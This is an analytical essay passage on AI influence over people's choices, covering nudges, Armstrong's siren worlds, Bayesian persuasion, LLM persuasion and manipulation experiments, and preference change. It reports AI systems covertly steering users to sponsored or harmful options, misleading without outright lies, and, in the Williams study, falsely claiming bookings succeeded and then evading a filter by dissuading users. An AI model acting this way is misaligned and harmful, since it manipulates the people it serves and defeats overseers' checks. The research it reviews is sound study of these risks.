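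Defaults work more reliably than most ways of influencing choices, but their effects vary widely. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, cite a default that worked in ten of eleven groups, with effects from about 0.2 to 0.9. They also cite a clinic that mailed people a ready-made appointment for a colonoscopy. Attendance was 22% lower than among people who had to book their own.

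### From the average lever to the best one

These figures are less reassuring about an AI that chooses a tactic for each person than about a government that sends everyone the same letter. The AI's results depend on how much the effects vary between people and how well it can predict them.

The effects of nudges vary a lot. In the Mertens data, if publication bias is severe, the average effect is 0.08 and 95% of effects fall between -0.92 and 1.08, so many nudges do nothing or backfire while others work well. Joe and colleagues call the average meaningless because it mixes reminders to go to bed with changes to a lunch menu.

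Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also questions how the average fell to nearly zero. Both teams of critics used models that assume the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. A curve centred near zero needs about as many negative effects as positive ones, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive, so these models treat the negative half as unpublished. But most nudges may instead have small positive effects and a few large ones, and the data can't show which is right. Even under the critics' models, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect between 0.26 and 0.44.

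A rough calculation shows how much an AI could gain by choosing among levers. According to Replication Index, the model used by Maier and colleagues implies true effects with a standard deviation of about 0.3 around the average of 0.04. Suppose an AI has ten levers whose effects on the farmer vary by that much. The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so the best lever would have an effect of about 0.50, more than the figure Mertens and colleagues started with. If the AI's predictions correlate at only 0.5 with the true effects, the lever it picks would still have an average effect of about 0.27.

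This calculation overstates the AI's influence, because some of the variation has nothing to do with levers. The largest effect in the data, d = 3.08, comes from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when the staff served them 50% more. Many people cleared their plates and so ate identical amounts, which made the standard deviation very small and d very large. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. Barbara Rolls, who ran the study, told Joe and colleagues that the study didn't involve a nudge.

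Differences between studies also don't measure differences between people. If a default raises acceptance by ten points in half the population and lowers it by ten in the other half, the average effect in a trial will be zero. An AI that can tell the two halves apart could raise acceptance by ten points in both by reversing the default for the second half. But the average would also be zero if the default had no effect on anyone, in which case the AI would gain nothing by tailoring it.

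Hrnjic and Tomczak (2019), in *Machine learning and behavioral economics for personalized choice architecture*, set out the rule such an AI would follow. For person i with known traits Πᵢ, it picks the nudge u with the highest predicted chance of success:

δᵢ = arg max over u of P(success | Πᵢ, u).

The options include not nudging at all, which spares people whom any nudge would put off. Hrnjic and Tomczak warn that an inaccurate model would give many people the wrong nudges, and that people who notice the nudging may adapt to it. Szaszi and colleagues point out that even experts currently struggle to predict which nudge will work where. This is a weak limit on a superintelligence, because Chiron already often predicts the direction of an effect on a group.

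A better reason for doubt is that nudges may work mainly on people who already want what is offered. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a recent review, concludes that a nudge's success depends on this. It also concludes that telling people about the nudge makes no difference, so a rule that AIs must disclose the nudges they use might achieve little. But a farmer who doesn't want to sell probably won't be swayed by a well-chosen default.

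She is less safe from a well-chosen offer. Nudge trials hold the offer fixed and change its presentation, whereas an AI can search for a different offer, including one she already half wants. Even a small influence can change her choice if the options look almost equally good. Suppose C's error were 23, so that C looked worth 3 and she took B, gaining 4. If the AI made C look 2 points better, she would take C instead and lose 20. Even a 1.4-percentage-point increase in acceptance would also mean 14,000 extra acceptances if an AI made the same offer to a million people.

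### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, took the idea of choosing options for their appeal to its extreme in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). He imagined an evil superintelligence that can only design possible future worlds and show them to people. If they inspect a world and approve of it, the AI's plan honestly brings it about. The AI would design what he calls a siren world, one that looks irresistible and hides terrible suffering where the inspectors won't find it. At first it might seem strange and even frightening. Each closer look would give the inspectors some insight into their own values, until every doubt had become another reason to approve. A whole world is far more complicated than any set of checks people could run on it, so it has plenty of room for hidden suffering.

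Armstrong then argues that the danger doesn't depend on an evil AI. If siren worlds are possible, a thorough enough search through all possible worlds will find them, whoever runs it and for whatever reason. The search will also find what he calls marketing worlds, the worlds that are best at winning approval. These contain no deliberately hidden evil, but the effort spent on making them look good may leave little for actually improving them. Armstrong compares two superintelligences, one with a population of happy people whom it leaves free, the other with puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything. If an outside observer scores both worlds on a test that the superintelligences know about, the world of puppets will probably score higher.

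Deliberate deceit requires someone who knows the truth and wants another person to believe something else. A marketing world doesn't need such a person, because the search keeps whatever people approve of, and everything it shows them may be true. An AI that chose offers by their acceptance rates would work the same way. It could show offer C to thousands of farmers because C sold well, without ever estimating what C was worth to them. A rule against fraud would be hard to apply to such an AI, since an investigator could read all its records and find neither a lie nor a plan to mislead.

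Armstrong suggests searching less hard. People could choose at random among the worlds they find acceptable, since siren worlds should be rare among them. Or they could pick the best of a limited number, although he guesses that they would need at least a trillion random worlds to find a good one. He prefers to restrict the search to realistic futures. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future allow about 33 million outcomes (2²⁵), which is probably too few to include a marketing world. This restriction works only if none of the decisions creates an AI that seeks approval.

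### Whether the best-looking option is still the best bet

Armstrong's readers disputed most of this. One argued that if a world's appearance is people's best estimate of how good it is, the best-looking world is still their best choice, even if it turns out worse than it looks. Choosing at random from less attractive worlds should turn out worse on average.

In simple cases, a search for the most appealing offer does benefit the farmer, although the offer it finds is worth less than she expects. Suppose there are a thousand offers, and their real values and the errors in how she judges them are independent and follow bell curves around zero, each with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the most appealing offer will seem to be worth about 46 but will really be worth about 23, because half of its apparent value is error. The offer with the highest real value would be worth about 32 on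 average, and one chosen at random would be worth zero.

That result depends on large errors being no more common than large benefits. Suppose instead that one offer in a thousand is a trap that looks better than any sound offer. A search through ten offers has about a 1% chance of including a trap, while a search through ten thousand is almost certain to include one. The farmer will choose the trap, so each improvement in the search makes her worse off. Whether Armstrong or this reader is right therefore depends on how often options look far better than they are, which will differ between a bag of flour and a forty-year contract.

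Another reader doubted that marketing worlds would arise at all, because good things tend to come together. If engineers ask only for a fast and efficient car, they will also get an aerodynamic one. A society with excellent education and fairly shared wealth would probably have little crime, even if nobody had asked for it. Armstrong replied that extreme searches break such links. The world with the lowest possible abortion rate might be one with no conceptions, or no humans. Armstrong also presumed that the AI in a marketing world would have total but discreet control over the inhabitants, because that would help it make the world look good. The reader answered that a society made of real people can't be adjusted one feature at a time, and that such control would rule out liberty, which people would surely have asked for. Armstrong replied that this was the problem, because optimising for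 appearance sacrifices other things people value. No AI has that control in a voluntary-choice system, which strengthens the reader's case. But a single offer can easily look better than it is, as when someone paints over damp because that costs less than curing it.

Readers also criticised the remedy. One was horrified by the idea of deliberately pursuing the wrong goal less effectively. Another pointed out that AIs with slightly botched good intentions are probably more common than AIs with exactly the right ones, so a random choice among acceptable-looking worlds could still often go wrong. Armstrong later shifted his position somewhat. When a reader asked whether carefully modelling people's preferences, and the uncertainty about them, would deal with the problem, he agreed that it largely would, though he thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful.

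The objection that applies least to a voluntary-choice system came from a reader who asked why anyone would make the search more powerful than the inspection. Engineers designing a way to choose humanity's future could avoid that imbalance, but in a voluntary-choice system the AI searches and the person inspects, so the imbalance is there from the start unless she has help. On her own, she can reduce it by considering only offers she can judge. If the AI may offer her only a price per acre for a field she has farmed for thirty years, it will find few ways to fool her, however hard it searches. It will find many more in a contract that pays her partly in shares, leases the farmhouse back to her and changes its terms after ten years.

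## Influencing choices through conversation

The farmer has reason to ask questions about a long contract, and the AI can answer them. Its answers can change how an offer looks to her without changing the offer. The rules forbid the AI to lie, but a speaker who tells only the truth can still steer a listener, even one who reasons perfectly.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a judge who must convict or acquit a defendant. She considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows which investigation he chose.

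If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone, since any given defendant is probably innocent. If he runs a test that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. He does best with a less accurate test that every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones fail. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones fail. The judge knows these rates, so she correctly puts the chance that someone who failed is guilty at 30 in 60. At one half she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and a test that cleared one more innocent person would give her a reason to convict. She therefore convicts about 60 defendants in 100, knowing that only 30 are guilty.

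Every report was true and the judge made no error of reasoning. Probability theory requires her beliefs about guilt to average 30% over all defendants, and they do, since she thinks 60 of them are each 50% likely to be guilty and is certain that the other 40 are innocent. But the prosecutor controls how her beliefs spread around that average by choosing what to investigate. The information doesn't help her judge more accurately, because she judges 70 defendants in 100 correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without listening.

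An AI that wants zinc could do the same with surveys. Suppose selling would benefit three farmers in ten, and each farmer will sell if she thinks she has at least an even chance of benefiting. The AI could commission many different honest valuations and forecasts. It picks one that will favor selling for every farmer who would benefit and for three in seven of those who wouldn't. It shows each farmer the method and the result, and six in ten sell.

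The same theory implies a limit on the AI's influence. If a listener initially believes with probability p that acting is right, and acts only when she is at least t sure, truthful information can get her to act with a probability of at most p/t. If 30% of defendants were guilty, a judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most a third of all defendants. If selling were good for only one farmer in a hundred, and farmers sold only when they were at least 50% sure it was good for them, the AI could persuade at most two in a hundred to sell.

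The AI also has to know t, which a choice model could supply. Robertson extends the example to a judge who minds wrongful convictions more than wrongful acquittals. The prosecutor still gains even if she is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, but only if he doesn't underestimate her aversion. If she needs 60% certainty, she convicts nobody when the test is designed for 50%, but half of all defendants when it is designed for 60%.

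Bayesian persuasion, as Kamenica (2019) defines it, concerns people who understand how the information they receive was produced. Few customers do, because they rarely learn which surveyors the seller considered and turned down, so a seller could usually do better against them than against the judge. The economist Tadepalli applied the model to persuasive AI in *Bayesian Persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there objected that in most real cases nobody could list all the possible states of the world. That is a problem for calculating the best possible test, but a seller who only wants a good one can manage by knowing which surveyor tends to be optimistic.

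### What a shopping assistant asks and leaves out

In a conversation, the AI also chooses what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports a test of this in 40 simulated purchases. An AI agent questioned a simulated shopper, and a language model then picked a product based on the answers. The model picked the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions and in 70% after questions aimed at helping the sponsor. In all 12 extra cases, the shopper ended up with a less suitable product. No real people took part, so the result only illustrates how the method could work. An AI might ask the farmer how much she would like to stop worrying about the weather, never ask whether her daughter wants the farm, and then give advice that fits everything she told it.

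In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular ebook readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without telling the readers, the researchers had designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The last column below shows how accurately readers identified the promoted books, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

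| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy at spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

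Moving from search to chat made little difference, but the instruction to persuade made a large one. The warning and labels reduced the effect by less than six points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The models seem to have influenced readers most by underselling the other books. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. The experiment didn't control when the models did this, so the link may not be causal. Outright invention was rare, and only about three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of others. A rule against fraud would have caught the inventions and perhaps some of the embellishment, but not the flat descriptions, because describing a good book dully isn't lying.

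Afterwards, readers could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced real conviction. Weak preferences could also explain the result. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet most readers took the dollar, so they probably didn't care much which book they had picked. The chatbot was also choosing among books that already matched the reader's request. When options look almost equally good, a small push is enough to decide the choice, as it was with offers B and C. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can decide choices people feel weakly about, including many ordinary purchases.

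### Hidden aims and lists of tactics

The options differed far more in an experiment reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In it, 233 people each considered three imaginary problems. Some chose purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others chose how to handle emotional trouble, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price and a costly subscription. People rated the options, discussed them for at least ten turns with an assistant running on GPT-4o, and rated them again.

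The assistant came in three versions. The neutral one tried to help. The second secretly aimed to score points, earning 100 if the person came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and a list of eleven tactics from psychology, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
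|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Purchases: found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional problems: found the assistant helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |

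Giving GPT-4o the list of tactics didn't increase the harm. A hidden goal was enough, and the model had presumably already learned from its training how people persuade each other. Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchase group, 13.2% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal mentioned, unprompted, signs that it was trying to influence them. Among those whose assistant also had the tactics, 28.9% did, though the difference could be due to chance.

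These numbers would probably be lower if people were spending real money. Nobody bought anything, the products had no brand names, and a person shopping for an imaginary customer loses nothing by agreeing with the assistant. Some of the switches were from one harmful option to another, which helps explain why the neutral assistant's figure was as high as 28.3%. The difference between the assistants' figures is more informative than the figures themselves.

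A ban on lying would have stopped only some of the third assistant's tactics. It invented evidence in 3.9% of its messages about purchases. Much more often, it emphasized how pleasant the bad option would be (29.8%) or drew attention away from the drawbacks (23.1%).

Researchers at Google DeepMind came closer to testing such a ban directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. Some talked with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear. Others talked with a model that had a covert goal and instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation. A comparison group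 read cards with one-sided arguments.

On public policy, 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate contained such cues, against 8.8% from the model told not to deceive. Yet both versions won over more people than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. On investments, the manipulative version did better on only one of four measures, and both versions got more people than the cards did to stake a small bonus on their chosen fund. On supplements, however, the manipulative version was better at getting people to change sides, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held.

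Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, perhaps because people noticed them or because the model used them when it was already failing to persuade. This is a problem for laws that ban manipulative techniques, because an AI could give up the most recognisable ones and keep most of its influence, at least on policy and investments.

### Facts and personalised messages

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than a 200-word written message.

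The researchers tried eight ways of instructing the models. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points. Models told to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than those given the simple instruction, as did models told to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

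Personalisation added only 0.43 points, and no method of personalisation added as much as one point. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and trained some models on this information together with nine facts such as age, gender and party. This result should surprise anyone who expects a superintelligence to manipulate people through their psychological profiles.

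This result is somewhat less reassuring than it looks. A chatbot without a profile still reads what the person types and answers her objections, so 0.43 points is the gain from adding a profile to an already responsive conversation. The profiles were also thin. Binz and colleagues found that age, gender and education hardly help a model predict an individual's choices, so there is little reason to expect them to help much in persuading that person. Akbulut and colleagues point out that other researchers have found messages tailored to psychological profiles significantly more persuasive, and that the disagreement may come partly from different definitions of personalisation. Salvi's chatbots often linked a sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes, and readers chose sponsored books more often when the chatbots did this. The evidence so far supports scepticism about personalising from a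 short questionnaire, but we can infer little from it about an AI that has kept the farmer's accounts for ten years.

Hackenburg and colleagues also built a small version of the system described earlier, which combines a predictive model with search. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At every turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to have the largest effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. The gain for leading commercial models averaged only 0.63 points, possibly because their drafts were too alike, a limit that a superintelligence could presumably overcome by writing more varied replies.

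Larger models were more persuasive, but only gradually so. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points, so at that rate a thousandfold increase would add fewer than five. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because of their later training, so size alone is a poor guide to how persuasive future models will be.

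The settings that made models most persuasive also made them least accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, with 29.7% of its claims inaccurate. A rule against fraud may still leave an AI with most of its persuasive power. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of models making more claims than they have accurate information to support. An honest AI would need many true claims that favour its offer, and a superintelligence should find them easily.

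### Contests with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In text conversations, they moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The researchers also estimated the individual effects of 275 human persuaders, and none of the estimates exceeded the AI's average.

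Then 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their slight improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI still won by 4.1 points.

The gap disappeared when the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the debaters' limits, it tied with the coached debaters almost exactly, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. So the models were superhuman in how much relevant material they could produce, but about as good as a coached champion when limited to about 50 words per reply. None of these trials tested an AI that was also far better than any human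 at choosing which 50 words to write. Models more capable than those in the trials already exist.

People mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones, which makes the volume of claims matter more. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

The AI was also better at persuading people to give away small sums of money. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

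These effects faded over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants, in most cases about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. Participants who were offered the chance to donate a new bonus about four and a half months after the first also showed no remaining effect. Fading gives some protection against political persuasion, since people vote on a fixed date and hear from other sides before it, but it is less help to a farmer who signs at the end of the conversation. A cooling-off period would let some of the effect wear off, but it might have to be long, since people who had talked to GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect after a month.

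### Persuading people against their own interests

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think chance limits how well anyone can perform at some tasks, and that trained people are already close to that limit. On a podcast from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Narayanan also doubted that any "magic piece of text" could persuade someone of a thing they never wanted to believe.

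Part of this reasoning now looks wrong. The AI was much better than champion debaters at changing opinions in a text conversation, so the debaters were not close to the ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks, but it seems to have decided the result of that contest. They did concede that it was unclear how much to allow for minor human limits, such as limited patience.

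The prediction has not been refuted, mainly because nobody has tested it. Changing an opinion about a policy requires no sacrifice. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little, and people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such low stakes in an earlier evaluation, where the most a participant could give up was a £20 bonus. Sabour's study included harmful options, but they were hypothetical, and no human persuader competed with the AI. No ethics committee would approve the decisive experiment, which would compare how well an AI and a team of skilled fraudsters could persuade people to hand over their actual savings.

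Even if the prediction is right, people would still be at risk. Human fraudsters talk some people out of their savings, but each can work on only a few victims at a time. An AI that was merely as persuasive could talk to every farmer in the country on the same evening. It also wouldn't usually need to persuade anyone to act against what she believes to be her interest. The judge was trying to do justice throughout. The farmer who takes offer C thinks it is the best one available, and the AI only has to keep her thinking so until she signs.

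In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more broadly that people are hard to fool, and that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion by preachers, politicians and advertisers fail. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him on its podcast, he thinks people are, if anything, much too hard to influence. His argument is partly evolutionary. If listening to others had mostly harmed people, they would have stopped listening, much as animals that live in caves lose their sight.

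Several of the experiments are consistent with this view. Attempts that used fear or guilt tended to fail, lists of psychological tactics added nothing, and people responded best to what looked like evidence. Most of the effects wore off. However, Mercier's examples of failure mostly involve one message sent to a crowd. A chatbot can answer each person's objections, which made a sizeable difference in the 2025 experiments.

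Other results don't fit this account well. If it were right, people should be good at noticing when someone is misleading them. Yet they couldn't detect false claims, and when Salvi's chatbots tried to persuade readers without labels, fewer than a quarter noticed any bias. This may be because people judge claims largely by their source. They ask whether the speaker seems competent, has something to gain and has been right before. A fluent assistant that answers most questions well does better on these tests than a stranger at the door.

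Mercier's account also offers less protection than it seems to, because the AI can influence people who aren't gullible. Someone who ignores tricks and changes her mind only for good evidence is much like the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, where the prosecutor doubled his convictions by deciding what evidence the judge would see. The judge would have done better to order her own investigation, and the farmer can do the same if she can find a surveyor whom the AI didn't choose.

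## Changing what people want over time

In the cases so far, the AI changed the farmer's offers or her beliefs about them, while her standards stayed fixed. If dealing with the AI also changes her standards, she can consent to every step without making a mistake and still reach an outcome she would have refused at the start. A surveyor can estimate what her land would sell for, but nobody she hires can tell her how much she will care about the land in five years.

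### Selling a farm one field at a time

Suppose the farmer has five fields, and the AI will pay £65,000 for any of them. At the start, each is worth between £60,000 and £100,000 to her, counting what it means to her as well as what it earns. The whole farm is worth £400,000 to her, so she would refuse £325,000 for all of it. But she is happy to sell the field she values least. With less work to do, she spends more time in town, and after each sale, each remaining field is worth £10,000 less to her.

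| Field sold | Worth to her at the start | Worth to her when she sells it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £60,000 | £60,000 | £65,000 |
| Second | £70,000 | £60,000 | £65,000 |
| Third | £80,000 | £60,000 | £65,000 |
| Fourth | £90,000 | £60,000 | £65,000 |
| Fifth | £100,000 | £60,000 | £65,000 |

Each sale leaves her £5,000 better off by the standards she has when she makes it, and her error, e, is zero every time. By her original standards, she has lost £75,000 in total. By the standards she has at the end, the five fields are worth only £150,000, so she has gained £175,000 and may well thank the AI. The real value of the sales depends on which standards we use.

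The order of the sales matters, because she would have refused if the AI had asked for her best field first. Her ignorance also matters, because £5,000 would not have tempted her if she had known that the first sale would lead to losing the farm. An AI whose choice model includes how her choices change her could predict this, and the rule against fraud doesn't require it to tell her.

But the numbers don't show that anyone wronged her, because they would fit just as well if she had kept the farm out of duty to her father and slowly found that she preferred living in town. People often change this much after emigrating or having children, and a rule against ever changing what someone wants would forbid most teaching.

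### How easily wants change

The £10,000 drop is an invented figure, and real attachments may be harder to change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the evidence that people form their preferences partly by acting on them. After choosing between two things, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. People who have put money into a failing project tend to persist with it, even when stopping would be better.

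Kanwal and Tran distinguish passing wants from practical goals, from a person's idea of who she is, and from broad values such as security, which are relatively stable. They also report that choosing changes preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. A woman who has farmed the same land for thirty years probably wouldn't lose a tenth of her attachment with each sale. But she may have no strong view about who keeps her accounts or orders her seed, so an AI could start by taking over those tasks. Once it had taken over enough of the daily work, the farm might no longer feel like hers.

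Over a long relationship, a system's own objectives can become part of what the user wants, so it appears to serve her wishes while shaping them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a 2026 position paper, calls a process like this "preference laundering". Ordinary personalisation offers little protection against it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant aims to satisfy the preferences it currently infers and doesn't account for how the user may change.

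### Whose preferences count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into mathematical form. They start from the standard model of an AI that plans ahead. An action moves the world from one situation to another, a reward function scores each step, and the AI looks for the plan with the highest expected total. To this they add θ, the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change the person as well as the world, with probabilities

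T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where a is the action, s and θ are the situation and state of mind before it, and s′ and θ′ are those after it. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so the same step can score well by one and badly by another. On the farm, s is the set of fields she still owns and θ is how much she cares about them.

Before the AI can plan, someone has to decide which state of mind scores each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a flaw in every one:

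| Whose preferences score a step | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's at that moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | Rewards this even more, since her earlier objections don't count |
| Hers at the start | Can hold her to preferences she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still reward bad influence |
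| Hers at that moment, if they change only as they would have without the AI | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Hers at that moment, with the AI looking one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every set she could come to have, each with a veto | May leave the AI nothing to do |

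A voluntary-choice system comes closest to the first answer, because the person decides on each offer as they are when it arrives. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the flaw in this answer with Bob, who scores each conspiracy theory the AI shows him at −100. After seeing one, he becomes a believer and scores each later one at +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. They also prove that, in simple cases with two states of mind, changing a person is the best plan for an AI that looks far enough ahead if it can earn a higher average reward from the changed person than from the unchanged one. This holds however much reward the AI loses at first.

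Requiring consent at each step is stricter than requiring a high total. It would protect Bob, who would refuse the first conspiracy theory, but not the farmer, because each step on her path looks slightly good to her when she takes it. An AI in a voluntary-choice system therefore has a reason to look for paths like hers, and to split a change that people would refuse into steps that they would accept.

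Scoring everything by her original preferences would protect the farm, because by those preferences she loses £75,000. But original preferences can be bad. If Bob was already a believer when the AI recorded his preferences, the AI would keep him a believer and win him back if he drifted away. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that scored everything by his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

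Scoring by final preferences has the opposite problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than nagging does, so it soothes hers. Alice ends up eating badly and truly content, though this outcome might have horrified her at the start.

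The veto is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a plan π only if

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(doing nothing) for every state of mind θ she could reach,

where EUθ is the expected total as θ would score it. In effect, it asks for a Pareto improvement among one person's possible selves. On the farm this works rather well at first. The AI could buy two fields, because her original self would break even on them (£130,000 for land worth £130,000 to her) and all her later selves would gain. It would have to stop at the third. But suppose that a grandchild could make her value every field £10,000 more than she did at the start. The rule would then forbid even the first sale, which she wants now and might never regret.

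Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula will settle the matter. Changing the story about Bob without changing the numbers can make the influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone can't identify the right answer. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. That is true, but a friend usually has little idea how their help will change someone, and little power to choose the change. A superintelligence might be able to predict and choose it, which would make the lack of a theory matter more.

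### Influence that nobody intended

An AI could change what people want without planning to. If developers train a model to win people's approval, training strengthens whatever behavior won approval, including behavior that won it by influencing those people.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration with small models and simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft. Most approved of sound advice, but some approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users responded well to encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. This won the most approval, because encouraging the other 98% would have reduced it. Standard tests for flattery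 and toxicity showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model.

Another setting resembles a voluntary-choice system with a rule against fraud. A booking assistant ran into errors when it tried to buy tickets, and users disliked hearing about them, so it learned to say falsely that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the assistant learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

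The users were simulated, and the researchers decided what they would approve of. The conversations lasted one or two turns. Training on longer conversations, of up to ten turns, was unstable and didn't significantly increase the harm, so the experiment is poor evidence about influence that takes years.

Companies have since reported the results of training on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that Meta trained to attract the heart symbols users can attach to replies. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the ordinary one, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also started saying goodbye for no reason, in some conversations turn after turn. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing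 "bye" had been twice as likely to get one. After training, the share of replies with that word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

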